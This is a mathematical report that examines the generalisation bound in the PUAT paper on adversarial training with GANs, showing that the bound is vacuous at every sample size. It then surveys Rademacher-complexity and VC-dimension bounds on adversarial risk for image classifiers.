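The same mismatch between discriminators and log ratios appears elsewhere in GAN theory. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) bound the KL divergence between a generator's distribution and the true one if weighted sums of the available discriminators can express the log ratio. The PUAT lemma drops this condition and has an added b/2 term instead. They also find that a set of discriminators must be large enough to tell distributions apart and small enough not to memorise the sample, so the sampling error in their bound depends on the size of that set. The sampling error in the PUAT lemma does not depend on it, because the proof applies Hoeffding's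 inequality as if the discriminator were fixed in advance.

### Where m and n enter

L_gan is defined with expectations, which PUAT estimates by averaging the discriminator's scores over samples. The scores range from −1 to 1, so each Hoeffding term has a factor of 2, the width of that range. Each term is then multiplied by the weight of its average in L_gan and by the ¼ from the lemma.

| Pairs the discriminator scores | Weight in L_gan | Hoeffding term for the average | Contribution to the bound on TV(P, P_GC)² |
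|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1 | 2√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ) | √( ln(1/δ) / (8m) ) |
| Pseudo-labelled | ½ | 2√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) | √( ln(1/δ) / (32n) ) |
| Generated | ½ | 2√( ln(1/δ) / (2m\|Z\|) ) | vanishes as \|Z\| grows |

For labelled pairs the factors multiply to 2 · 1 · ¼ = ½, and moving ½ inside the square root turns 2m into 8m. For pseudo-labelled pairs they multiply to ¼, which turns 2n into 32n.

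Zhang and colleagues then insert the discriminator with the largest empirical loss. The lemma states that TV(P, P_GC) ≤ B, where

B² = b/2 + ¼ max over D of L̂_gan + √( ln(1/δ) / (8m) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (32n) ).

Combining the steps gives their Theorem 4. With unlimited generator noise, for any δ between 0 and 1,

G_U ≤ 2 · B_1 · ( B + √( max over A of L̂_adv − R_2* ) / (2√2) )

with probability at least (1 − δ)².

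The square in the probability comes from using Hoeffding's inequality twice, once for the labelled examples and once for the unlabelled ones. If the two samples are independent and each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, both hold with probability at least (1 − δ)². At δ = 0.05 this is 0.9025, and without independence the union bound would still give 0.90.

The expression in the large brackets is the bound on TV(P, P_G) and TV(P, P_C) in the second part of Theorem 3. The first part bounds TV(P, P_C) using the classifier's ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled examples. That bound has a Hoeffding term in m but none in n, because the ordinary loss does not use unlabelled examples. Both bounds limit the distance between the classifier's distribution and the true one, and each contains a loss that training lowers. The theorem supports the conclusion that both bounds can be lowered,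 but a training step that lowers one loss may still raise the other. That conclusion is weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues draw, which is that PUAT can improve accuracy and robustness without conflict even when data are finite.

### What an unlabelled example is worth

The two sample terms are equal when 8m = 32n, or n = m/4. With 4,000 labelled examples, 1,000 unlabelled ones make the unlabelled term equally small. By these terms alone, unlabelled examples are at least as useful as labelled ones, since a quarter as many give the same precision.

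The benefit of one more example depends on how many of each kind the developer already has. Differentiating the terms shows that an extra unlabelled example lowers their sum more than an extra labelled one when n is below about 0.63m, and less when n is above that. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 training images and removed them from 46,000, so n was 11.5 times m. At those sizes, one more labelled image lowers the sum about as much as 78 more unlabelled images.

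The factor of four comes from a choice of weights in the loss. Li and colleagues' model gives pseudo-labelled pairs a weight α and generated pairs a weight 1 − α, with α fixed at ½. PUAT uses the same value. For a general α, the lemma's argument gives 8n/α² in place of 32n, and the two terms are equal at n = α²m. With α = 0.1, for instance, 40 unlabelled examples would match 4,000 labelled ones. This is because the discriminator's loss would hardly depend on the pseudo-labelled pairs, so a poor estimate of their average score would have little effect, and not because each unlabelled image is very informative about P.

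The term in n also does not account for errors in the pseudo-labels. It measures how precisely n pseudo-labelled pairs estimate the discriminator's average score under P_C, and P_C may be far from P. Suppose the generator is perfect but the classifier labels every picture a cat. Half the pseudo-labelled pairs are wrong, so a quarter of the mixture is wrong and TV(P, P_GC) is 0.25. With a billion unlabelled pictures, the term in n would be negligible, but the distance would still be 0.25.

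The theorem accounts for these errors through the training losses. In this case the best discriminator reaches an L_gan of 0.5, and the classifier's loss on generated dogs is very large. Finding the errors requires labelled examples, because the discriminator can learn only from true pairs that dog pictures belong with the label "dog". More unlabelled images may still help the networks learn a better classifier, and any improvement would appear as lower losses.

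The experiments also use samples that the theorem does not cover. When labels are scarce, Zhang and colleagues add unlabelled images to the set that the discriminator treats as true, each with the classifier's most probable label. They argue that this does not disrupt training. If the added label matches the classifier's prediction in the GAN loss, the two contributions cancel, and otherwise the discriminator pushes the classifier towards its most probable label. But the theorem assumes that all m pairs are drawn from P, so pairs labelled by the classifier cannot count towards m.

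### What happens as the data grow

Zhang and colleagues observe that the bound decreases as either m or n grows. They conclude that more labelled or unlabelled data reduces the adversary gap and gives PUAT a stronger attack to train against, which should make the classifier more robust. They offer this as a reason PUAT withstands attacks better than most of the methods they compare it with.

The bound decreases if the two training losses, b, B_1 and R_2* stay fixed. However, they all depend on the trained networks, and adding data changes those networks. L̂_adv may rise as m grows, because a classifier that fits 1,000 images almost perfectly may fit 10,000 less well if the larger set contains harder cases. L̂_gan may fall, because a discriminator can memorise a small labelled set and score it highly, but a larger set is harder to memorise. B_1 and b are maxima over images, so one badly handled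 image can raise either, even if the new networks are better on average. The theorem does not determine which of these changes will be largest.

Even with all these quantities fixed, more data does not drive the bound to zero. As m and n go to infinity, B² approaches b/2 plus a quarter of the GAN loss, and the term containing L̂_adv does not change. A smaller upper bound also does not guarantee a smaller gap, because the gap could rise from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, while the bound falls from 3 to 2. Showing that more data reduces the gap would require measuring the gap at several values of m and n, or proving a lower bound on it for small samples.

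## What the bound amounts to in numbers

Zhang and colleagues do not compute a value of their bound for any of their experiments. The calculation below is original to this report, not taken from a published critique. It uses only the definitions in the theorem, so a reader can repeat it with a calculator.

The theorem limits the adversary gap G_U to 2 · B_1, where B_1 is a largest worst-case loss, times the sum of B and a second term. The second term comes from the loss on attacked images and cannot be negative. The sample sizes enter through B:

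B² = b/2 + ¼ max over D of L̂_gan + √( ln(1/δ) / (8m) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (32n) ).

### A floor that more data cannot lower

The quantity b is 1 plus the largest value of log(P/P_GC). P and P_GC both integrate to 1, so their ratio is at least 1 somewhere, which makes b at least 1. The largest GAN loss is at least 0, because a discriminator that gives every pair the same score has a loss of 0. So B² is at least ½ and B is at least 0.707, whatever m and n are.

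The table shows the most favourable case, with b = 1, no GAN loss, no contribution from the attacked loss and δ = 0.05. The third row has the sample sizes that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

| Labelled m | Unlabelled n | Sum of the two sample terms | B | Right side of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 1.191 | 2.38 · B_1 |
| 100 | 1,150 | 0.070 | 0.755 | 1.51 · B_1 |
| 4,000 | 46,000 | 0.011 | 0.715 | 1.43 · B_1 |
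| 1,000,000 | 11,500,000 | 0.001 | 0.708 | 1.415 · B_1 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0.707 | 1.414 · B_1 |

For a nonnegative loss, G_U is at most B_1 · TV(P, P_G). TV never exceeds 1, so we know without any data that G_U is at most B_1. The theorem's bound is never less than 1.41 · B_1, so it is vacuous at every sample size.

Dropping the unnecessary factor of 2 lowers the floor to 0.71 · B_1. The bound can then fall below B_1, but only for a narrow range of b. At the CIFAR-10 sample sizes, b must be below 1.98, so no pair may be more than about 2.7 times as likely in reality as in the mixture P_GC.

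One confident mistake is enough to leave that range. Suppose a real picture certainly shows a cat, the generator never produces it, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.01. The mixture then assigns the pair of this picture and the label "cat" only 1/200 of its true probability, so b is at least 6.3 and B is at least 1.77.

The theorem's bound can be far above the true gap, as the cat and dog example from the derivation shows. In that example, the worst-case loss never exceeded 5, and the gap could not exceed 0.5. The largest ratio of P to P_GC is 0.5/0.45, so b is 1.105. The GAN loss of 0.2 brings B to 0.776. Even if the attack adds nothing to the classifier's loss on generated images, the second term is 0.053, and the theorem limits the gap to 2 · 5 · (0.776 + 0.053) = 8.3 with unlimited data.

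The floor comes from the step that replaces |P − P_GC| by P + P_GC, which integrates to 2 even when the two distributions are equal. Keeping |P − P_GC| would give

TV(P, P_GC)² ≤ (b/2) · TV(P, P_GC) + ¼ L_gan.

With no GAN loss, this limits TV(P, P_GC) to b/2, which is still at least ½. Because of the factor of 2 in front, the theorem's right side would be at least B_1, the bound that holds without any data.

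### The lemma holds without any data

The lemma behind the theorem bounds TV(P, P_GC) by B with probability at least (1 − δ)². But this inequality always holds, because b alone gives a tighter limit.

TV is the total amount by which P exceeds P_GC. If P is at most r times P_GC at every pair, then the excess at any pair is at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of P. Adding up over all pairs gives TV ≤ 1 − 1/r. By the definition of b, the largest possible r is exp(b − 1), so

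TV(P, P_GC) ≤ 1 − exp(1 − b).

| b | Limit from b alone | Least possible B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 1.5 | 0.393 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 1 |

TV is at most 1, but B exceeds 1 when b is above 2. The limit on TV from b alone is therefore always smaller than B. When b is 1, P and P_GC are the same distribution, so the TV distance between them is 0, but the lemma only guarantees that it is at most 0.707.

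The terms in m and n thus only add to a quantity that is already large enough without them. The failure probability δ also serves no purpose, because the lemma and the theorem always hold when the theorem's last square root is defined. For the same reason, errors in the proof do not make the result false, but any attempt to remove the floor has to deal with them.

### Images that only the generator produces

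The second term in the theorem is √( max over A of L̂_adv − R_2* ) / (2√2). R_2* is the average uncertainty about the label of a generated image minus KL(P_G(x)‖P(x)), the divergence from the distribution of generated images to that of real images, ignoring labels. If the generator puts any probability on images that P cannot produce, this divergence is infinite, which makes the bound infinite too.

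This is probably the usual case, because natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all pixel values, as do the outputs of a generator that starts from a short noise vector, and two thin regions need not overlap much. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that image distributions and GAN generators often have very peaked densities or none at all. They use this to explain experiments in which a generator's likelihood on real test images got worse while its GAN loss improved. That likelihood reflects the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(P‖P_G), but the experiments still show that a falling GAN loss need not keep a KL divergence small.

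We can make a rough estimate from the small network that Sehwag and colleagues used to tell real images from generated ones. Suppose its accuracy is 99% on both kinds of image. The network then labels a generated image as generated with probability 0.99 and a real image as generated with probability 0.01, so the TV between the two distributions is at least 0.98. The KL divergence is at least 0.98 · ln 99, or about 4.5. The second term in the theorem is then at least 0.75, and the whole right side is at least 2.9 · B_1.

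The same figure limits any repair based on total variation (TV). If the TV between real and generated images is at least 0.98, then even if we knew it exactly, we could conclude only that G_U is at most some number between 0.98 · B_1 and B_1. The gap G_U itself might be tiny, since the faint traces that distinguish generated images from real ones may have nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes.

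### Fitting and checking on the same examples

Hoeffding's inequality requires the generator, the classifier and the discriminator to be fixed in advance, but PUAT fits all three to the same m labelled and n unlabelled examples that the lemma uses to estimate the GAN loss.

The discriminator is easier to handle than one might expect. For a fixed generator and classifier, the best discriminator on the true distributions is also fixed, although unknown, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Its empirical loss is at most the largest empirical loss of any discriminator. The lemma uses that largest loss, so this comparison has the direction the lemma needs.

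The largest empirical loss is almost uninformative if the discriminator can be any function. With continuous images, no two of the finitely many examples coincide unless the generator copies one. A discriminator can therefore score 1 on each labelled pair and −1 on each generated or pseudo-labelled pair, even if the generator and classifier are perfect. The empirical GAN loss is then 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and B² is at least ½ + ½, so B is at least 1.

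With a limited discriminator, the problem is the fitted generator, which might reproduce only the m labelled images with their labels. Any discriminator would then have the same average score on the generated pairs as on the labelled ones, so the copying could not be detected from the training data. But P_G would put all its probability on m images, to which a continuous P gives probability zero, so the TV between P_G and P would be 1. The difference would show up on fresh labelled images. Hoeffding's inequality does not rule out such a generator, because the generator was fitted to the same sample used for the check.

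A union bound would extend the theorem to every network that training might have produced. Zhang and colleagues use the classifier WRN-28-10, which has about 36.5 million parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are K = 2 to the power 1,168,000,000 possible classifiers. The union bound replaces ln(1/δ) in the theorem with ln(K/δ), which raises the numerator from 3.0 to about 810 million.

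| Sample term in B² | Classifier fixed in advance | Union bound over all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| m = 4,000 | 0.0097 | 159 |
| n = 46,000 | 0.0014 | 23 |

B would rise from 0.715 to about 13.5, counting only the classifiers. Bringing the labelled term back to 0.0097 would take about a trillion labelled images. Finer measures of capacity could give much smaller figures than this count, but the theorem includes none.

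### Unlimited noise, limited labels

Zhang and colleagues let the number of noise vectors go to infinity and drop the sampling error for generated pairs. But PUAT takes the labels of its generated images from the m labelled examples, so adding noise vectors produces more images for each label without changing the mix of labels.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, but a sample of 100 labels contains 58 cats and 42 dogs. If the discriminator gives generated cats a score of 1 and generated dogs a score of −1, the average score is 0.16, whereas the true proportions would give 0. Generating a billion pictures per label would not remove this error.

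The m|Z| generated pairs, with |Z| noise vectors per label, are therefore not independent. For a fixed discriminator and generator, one can average the score over all noise vectors for each label and then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the m labels. This leaves a term √( ln(1/δ) / (32m) ) in B². With 4,000 labels the term is only 0.005, and it could disappear if the developer knows the true class proportions.

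The omission matters more for the attacked loss. Even with unlimited noise, its sampling error is b_2 · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ), where b_2 is the largest possible loss on an attacked image. If the loss is capped at 5, this error is 0.097 for 4,000 labels. Without a cap, cross-entropy has no largest value, so the error term is infinite.

### A bound without the floor

In the derivation, TV(P, P_GC) is half the best discriminator's GAN loss. This identity has no floor, and in principle it makes the KL divergences and b unnecessary. However, it requires the true distributions and an unrestricted discriminator, and on a finite sample such a discriminator can always reach a loss of 2.

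A way out is to restrict the discriminator and accept a weaker distance. Let F be a set of functions that map a picture and its label to a number between 0 and 1, and define

d_F(P, P_G) = max over f in F of | E_P f − E over P_G of f |.

If F contains every such function, d_F is the total variation distance. If F contains only networks with a limited number of parameters, d_F is the neural net distance described in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017).

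The weaker distance can still control the adversary gap, because the gap concerns only one function, the worst-case loss w. If w never exceeds M and F contains w/M, then

G_U ≤ M · d_F(P, P_G).

To estimate the right side, suppose first that F has K members and that the developer knows the class proportions, so that generated averages can be computed to any precision. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

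G_U ≤ M · ( max over f in F of | average of f on the m labelled examples − E over P_G of f | + √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) ) ).

The bound covers every generator at once, including one that copies its training images. The only sampling error is in the averages over real examples, and the union bound controls that error for every f simultaneously. A generator that matches the sample average of f is therefore also close to the true average.

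With a million functions in F, 4,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.047. If no function in F differs by more than 0.02 between the sample and the generator, G_U is at most 0.067 · M. With 16,000 labelled examples, the square-root term halves to 0.023. Unlike the original bound, this one is below the trivial value M in these examples and can go to zero.

Arora and colleagues prove the corresponding result for infinite sets of networks. Let p be the number of parameters of a discriminator. For scores between 0 and 1, the distance between two samples is within ε of the distance between the true distributions, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), once each sample has at least about

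p · log(L · p / ε) / ε²

examples, up to a constant factor. Here ε is the permitted error, not an attack budget, and L measures how strongly a change in the parameters can change the score. They also extend the result to the generators that arise at successive steps of training.

The drawback of a weak distance is that it can be small even when two distributions differ greatly. Arora and colleagues show that discriminators with p parameters cannot distinguish a distribution from a random sample of roughly p/ε² examples from it. A generator that can produce only those examples therefore passes the test, however many real images the discriminator is given. This is harmless for the adversary gap if F contains w/M, because the average worst-case loss is then nearly the same on the two distributions. It would be a problem for someone who wants the generator to produce every kind of cat.

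The condition that F contain w/M is demanding, because computing w requires running the trained classifier and solving the attacker's maximisation at every pair. If F must contain the worst-case loss of every WRN-28-10 classifier, the square-root term in the union bound is 318 at m = 4,000, and it falls below 1 only with more than 400 million labelled images. The requirement of Arora and colleagues is also severe, since p/ε² is 3.65 billion for this network at ε = 0.1, before including the logarithm and the constant.

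F need not contain w/M exactly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues show that if a weighted sum of functions in F approximates some function to within an error e, and the absolute weights add up to r, its averages under two distributions differ by at most

2e + r · d_F.

Suppose d_F is 0.02 and weights adding up to 10 approximate w/M to within 0.05. The gap is then at most (0.1 + 0.2) · M = 0.3 · M. A richer combination might reduce the error to 0.01 but need weights adding up to 40, which would raise the bound to 0.82 · M. Nobody has shown how well small networks approximate the worst-case loss of a large one, so these numbers are only illustrations.

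The number of unlabelled examples, n, does not appear in the repaired bound. The original theorem depended on n through the pseudo-labelled pairs, which are not needed to compare P with P_G directly. The proof splits P_G − P into two parts, subtracting half of P_C in one and adding it back in the other, so an exact calculation would cancel it. Unlabelled images can still help PUAT learn a better generator, which would show up in the measured difference between generated and labelled examples.

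### How fast a generator can learn a distribution

The original theorem suggests that P_G approaches P at a rate that depends on 1/√m and 1/√n. Whether any method can achieve this rate depends on how one measures the distance between P_G and P.

Without further assumptions, no sample is large enough for total variation (TV). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that a sample from a continuous distribution is always at TV distance 1 from that distribution, since it puts all its probability on finitely many points. A generator that is close to the sample in TV is therefore far from the true distribution in TV, though it may be close in a weaker distance.

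The Wasserstein distance is less strict than total variation (TV), because it penalizes a picture less the nearer it is to a real one. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that on bounded spaces, closeness in TV implies closeness in Wasserstein distance, but not the reverse.

In high dimension, even the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the true distribution falls extremely slowly as the sample grows. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is about 1 from the centre and two independent points are about 1.4 apart. Unless the sample is exponentially large in d, a new point is far from every point in it, and the Wasserstein distance stays above 1.1. Two samples from the same distribution therefore look far apart, which makes a perfect generator appear to have failed, while a generator that has memorised its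 training images appears to have succeeded.

According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the Wasserstein error falls like n^(−1/d) for n unlabelled images with d pixel values each. They also show that exponentially many examples are unavoidable in the worst case. Halving the error takes 2^d times as many images. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values each, that is about 10^925 times as many.

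Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which makes the problem easier. *Adversarial Networks and Autoencoders* (2019) replaces d with a dimension s that reflects how the data and the generator's outputs are spread out. If s were 20, halving the error would take about a million times as many images. That factor is far smaller than 10^925, but still far larger than the factor of four needed at a 1/√n rate.

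*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) finds the same dependence on dimension without a generator. It shows that the generalisation error of adversarial training is at most of the order of the Wasserstein distance between the labelled sample and the true distribution. The known rates for that distance then give a sample complexity that grows quickly with the dimension of the data.

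Restricting the discriminators restores the fast rate. For discriminators made of a single artificial neuron, on images scaled to length at most 1, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues obtain a sampling error of

( 4√2 + 4√ln(1/δ) ) / √n.

At δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.20 for 4,000 images and 0.06 for 46,000. Its rate does not depend on the number of pixels, and it is fast because the distance being bounded is easier to estimate than the Wasserstein distance. Using this distance to bound one close to the Wasserstein distance slows the rate to roughly n^(−1/(d+3)).

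In practice, PUAT is closer to the restricted case than to the theorem. Zhang and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which limits how fast the discriminator's score can change as the image changes. They adopted it to stabilise training, but such limits also reduce the capacity term in a generalisation bound. They also train the discriminator with a hinge loss, so the GAN loss in their experiments differs from the one in the theorem.

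Sehwag and colleagues offer a different way to keep a discriminator from relying on faint traces of the generator. They let an attacker perturb both real and generated images and ask how accurately the best discriminator can still tell them apart. Their measure, ARC, is the area between that accuracy and ½, plotted against the attacker's budget from zero upwards. If real and generated images lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.4, the best discriminator would be perfect up to a budget of 0.2 and would have to guess beyond it, so ARC would be 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1.

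They prove that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, with equality for such spheres, where the distance is 0.4. An upper bound on the distance would be more useful for a guarantee, since a small ARC does not rule out a large Wasserstein distance. In their experiments, though, ARC correctly ranked generators by how much robustness carried over to real images, while a standard measure of image quality did not.

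### The theorem as a qualitative guide

The early steps of the derivation by Zhang and colleagues are sound, and they already contain the main idea. Without the unnecessary factor of 2, they give

G_U ≤ B_1 · ( ½ TV(P_G, P_C) + TV(P, P_GC) ).

In the cat and dog example, this bound is 5 · (0.05 + 0.1) = 0.75, compared with 8.3 from the full theorem and a true maximum of 0.5. The bound can fall to zero, so the gap closes when the generator agrees with the classifier and their mixture agrees with the real data distribution. PUAT has the right training objective for this, because its attacked loss works towards the first condition and its GAN loss towards the second.

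There is also a good informal reason to expect more data to help by improving the generator. A generator is less able to succeed by copying when the discriminator is trained on more labelled pairs, and a classifier trained on more unlabelled images covers more of the real distribution. But this argument gives neither a rate nor a value for the gap. A developer can estimate the gap for a particular classifier by attacking generated and labelled images not used in training, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the attack finds the worst case.

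## Bounds on adversarial risk from labelled examples

PUAT's theorem compares attacks on generated images with attacks on real ones. Most theoretical work on robustness involves no generator and bounds the adversarial risk directly, using m labelled examples:

adversarial risk ≤ empirical adversarial risk + capacity term + confidence term.

The empirical adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss on the m examples. The confidence term shrinks like 1/√m, as in Hoeffding's inequality. The capacity term accounts for choosing the classifier using the same examples, and most of the research concerns the size of this term.

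In practice, the gap these two terms must cover is large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network trained on CIFAR-10 by the method of Mądry and colleagues, which correctly classified about 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Later training methods reduced the gap to about 20 percentage points (80% on training images and 60% on test images), according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

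### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of classifiers can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the m examples, and let σ_i be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the classifier whose losses best follow the coin, high on heads and low on tails. The complexity is the average success of this search:

Rad = E over σ of [ max over h of (1/m) · Σ σ_i · ℓ_i(h) ],

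where ℓ_i(h) is the worst-case loss of h on example i. A class with a single classifier has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. Suppose instead that every pattern of zeros and ones occurs as the losses of some classifier in the class. Then some classifier has loss 1 on all the heads and 0 on all the tails, and the complexity is ½.

For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

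R_adv(h) ≤ empirical adversarial risk of h + 2 · Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

A class that can fit every pattern has a capacity term of 1, which makes the bound vacuous. The same inequality holds without an attacker if ℓ_i(h) is the ordinary loss, so the question is how much an attack raises Rad.

### Linear classifiers under attack

Yin and colleagues answer this for linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The vector of weights is θ. In an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. To do the most harm to a cat picture, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε, which reduces the score by exactly ε · Σ|θ_i|.

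This loss of score is the same for every image. If the weight vector has length at most W, meaning that √(Σθ_i²) ≤ W, then Σ|θ_i| is at most W√d, with equality when all the weights have the same size. In the Rademacher complexity, the sum of the m coin signs multiplies this amount. That sum is typically about √m in size, and dividing by m leaves 1/√m. So for the scores,

Rad under attack ≤ Rad without attack + εW√d / √m.

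A better proof could not remove the extra term. Half the time, the coin signs add up to a negative number, and the search can then gain from the attack by choosing weights with the largest possible Σ|θ_i|. For large m, this alone makes the complexity at least about 0.4 · εW√d/√m. Yin and colleagues also prove that an attack never lowers the complexity.

This numerical example uses images with 784 pixels, like those in MNIST, and assumes that each has length at most 10 as a vector. It sets W = 1 and uses a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the score on the correct side rises from 0 to 1. The loss changes no faster than the score, so its complexity is no larger than the score's. Without an attack, the complexity is at most 10/√m. An attack with ε = 0.1 adds 0.1 · 28/√m = 2.8/√m. The table shows the sum of the capacity and confidence terms at δ = 0.05.

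| Labelled examples m | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.29 |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

At ε = 0.3, it takes about 3.4 times as many labelled examples to make the capacity term as small as it is without an attack.

If the developer limits Σ|θ_i| to at most W, instead of limiting the length of θ, the attack adds only εW/√m, which does not depend on the dimension. Yin and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. A larger penalty gave a smaller generalisation gap under attack, and the same happened with a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST.

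Another experiment tested the effect of dimension by replacing each pixel with four pixels of half its value, which quadruples d without changing the length of the image. The generalisation gap grew, but ε stayed the same while the pixel values halved, so the attack also became twice as strong relative to the image. If ε had also been halved, ε√d would not have changed, and the theorem would have predicted no increase. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attack.

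### From linear classifiers to networks

A similar term appears for neural networks. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers, consider all those whose spectral norms multiply to at most r. Yin and colleagues prove that under an ℓ∞ attack the complexity of this class is at least a constant times

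r · ( typical image length + ε√d ) / √m.

Without an attack, known upper bounds for networks with suitably limited weights grow only with the logarithm of the dimension.

This lower bound shows how slow uniform convergence can be, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Yin and colleagues give one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Because nobody can compute the worst-case loss of such a network efficiently, they use a computable surrogate that is never smaller. The attack then adds a term of 2ε·b₁·b₂/(γ√m) to the bound. Here b₁ limits the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer, b₂ limits a norm of the second layer, and γ is the margin by which the correct class must lead the others for a training example to count as correctly classified.

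The dimension does not appear in this term, but it can affect it through b₁. A first layer with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,400 weights, and if each has size 0.01, their absolute values sum to 784. With ε = 0.1, m = 60,000 and b₂ = γ = 1, the term is 0.64. The term is small only if most of the weights are close to zero.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that bounding the complexity of a surrogate loss cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. The guarantee on adversarial risk is still valid, because the surrogate loss is never lower than the worst-case loss. But the guarantee includes the surrogate loss on the training images, which may be much higher than the worst-case loss, so it does not explain why a network with 96% accuracy on attacked training images has only 47% on attacked test images.

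For some classes, an attack at most doubles the complexity, however strong the attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies one such class, which contains all functions with values between −1 and 1 whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. The paper uses the squared loss and an attacker who can move an input by a fixed distance. The highest and lowest values that a function in the class takes near each input define two functions that are also in the class. The worst-case loss is the larger of these two functions' ordinary losses, which gives the factor of two.

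Robustness still requires many labelled examples, because the class is so rich that its ordinary complexity is already very high. In their bound, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within η grows like (1/η)^d. Pinot and colleagues meet a similar obstacle with randomised classifiers. Their bound on the generalisation gap contains √(N/m), where N is the number of balls of the attacker's radius needed to cover the inputs. If the inputs fill a cube with sides ten times as long as those of the attacker's box, N is 10^d.

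### VC dimension

Rademacher complexity depends on the sample and on the size of the weights. VC dimension is cruder and depends only on which labels the classifiers can assign. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Classifiers that answer "cat" when a single number is above some threshold have V = 1, because they can give one point either label but cannot label the lower of two points "cat" and the higher one "dog".

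Without an attacker, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that for any η and δ, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution, to come within η of the lowest risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can do this by picking the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the sample.

Yin and colleagues report that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, proved that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. This is consistent with the √d in the Rademacher bound. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is already about d without an attack, so the VC bound depends on the dimension with or without one. The Rademacher bound avoids this dependence by limiting the weights, but the ℓ∞ attack brings it back.

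### When the best classifier on the sample fails

For other classes, an attack can make learning much harder. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class with VC dimension at most 1 on which minimising the empirical adversarial risk fails.

Suppose there are 300 pictures of cats, so different from one another that the attacker cannot turn any two of them into the same image. Each classifier in the class labels almost every image "cat". It is vulnerable on exactly 100 of the pictures, and near each of these it has one weak point, an altered image that it labels "dog". The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 pictures, and no two classifiers share a weak point.

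The VC dimension is at most 1. To shatter two images, the class would need one classifier that calls both "dog" and another that calls only one of them "dog". Both images would then be weak points of the first classifier. No other classifier has either image as a weak point, so no classifier calls only one of them "dog".

Now suppose that only 200 of the 300 pictures ever occur, all equally often. Some classifier is vulnerable only on the other 100, so its adversarial risk is 0. A learner who sees 100 examples can find many classifiers that are not vulnerable on any of them. At least 200 pictures remain unseen, and at least half of these occur, but the learner cannot know which. On average, at least 50 of the chosen classifier's 100 vulnerable pictures are among the 200 that occur, so its expected adversarial risk is at least 50/200, or 0.25, although its empirical adversarial risk is 0.

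More examples would solve this particular problem, so Montasser and colleagues combine such classes, one for every sample size, into a single class whose VC dimension is still at most 1. A proper learner must output a classifier from this combined class. For each proper learner and each number of examples, there is some distribution on which that learner fails.

An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the given class, can easily succeed in the example with 300 pictures by taking a majority vote of any three of the classifiers. Since no two classifiers share a weak point, at least two of the three correctly classify every image the attacker can produce.

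Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker can make. This learner trains classifiers on many small subsets of the data and combines them by a weighted procedure into a majority vote. If some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, the learner reaches adversarial risk η with a number of examples proportional to V · V*/η, apart from logarithms and a term in δ. V* is the dual VC dimension, obtained by exchanging the roles of images and classifiers. It is about as large as V for linear classifiers, but in general it can be almost 2^(V+1), which is about two million for V = 20.

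The learning problem is easier if the attacker has only k possible changes for each image. Montasser and colleagues report that *Improved generalization bounds for robust learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) proved a sample complexity of order V · k·log k / η², achieved by minimising the empirical adversarial risk. A later version reduced the dependence on k to log k.

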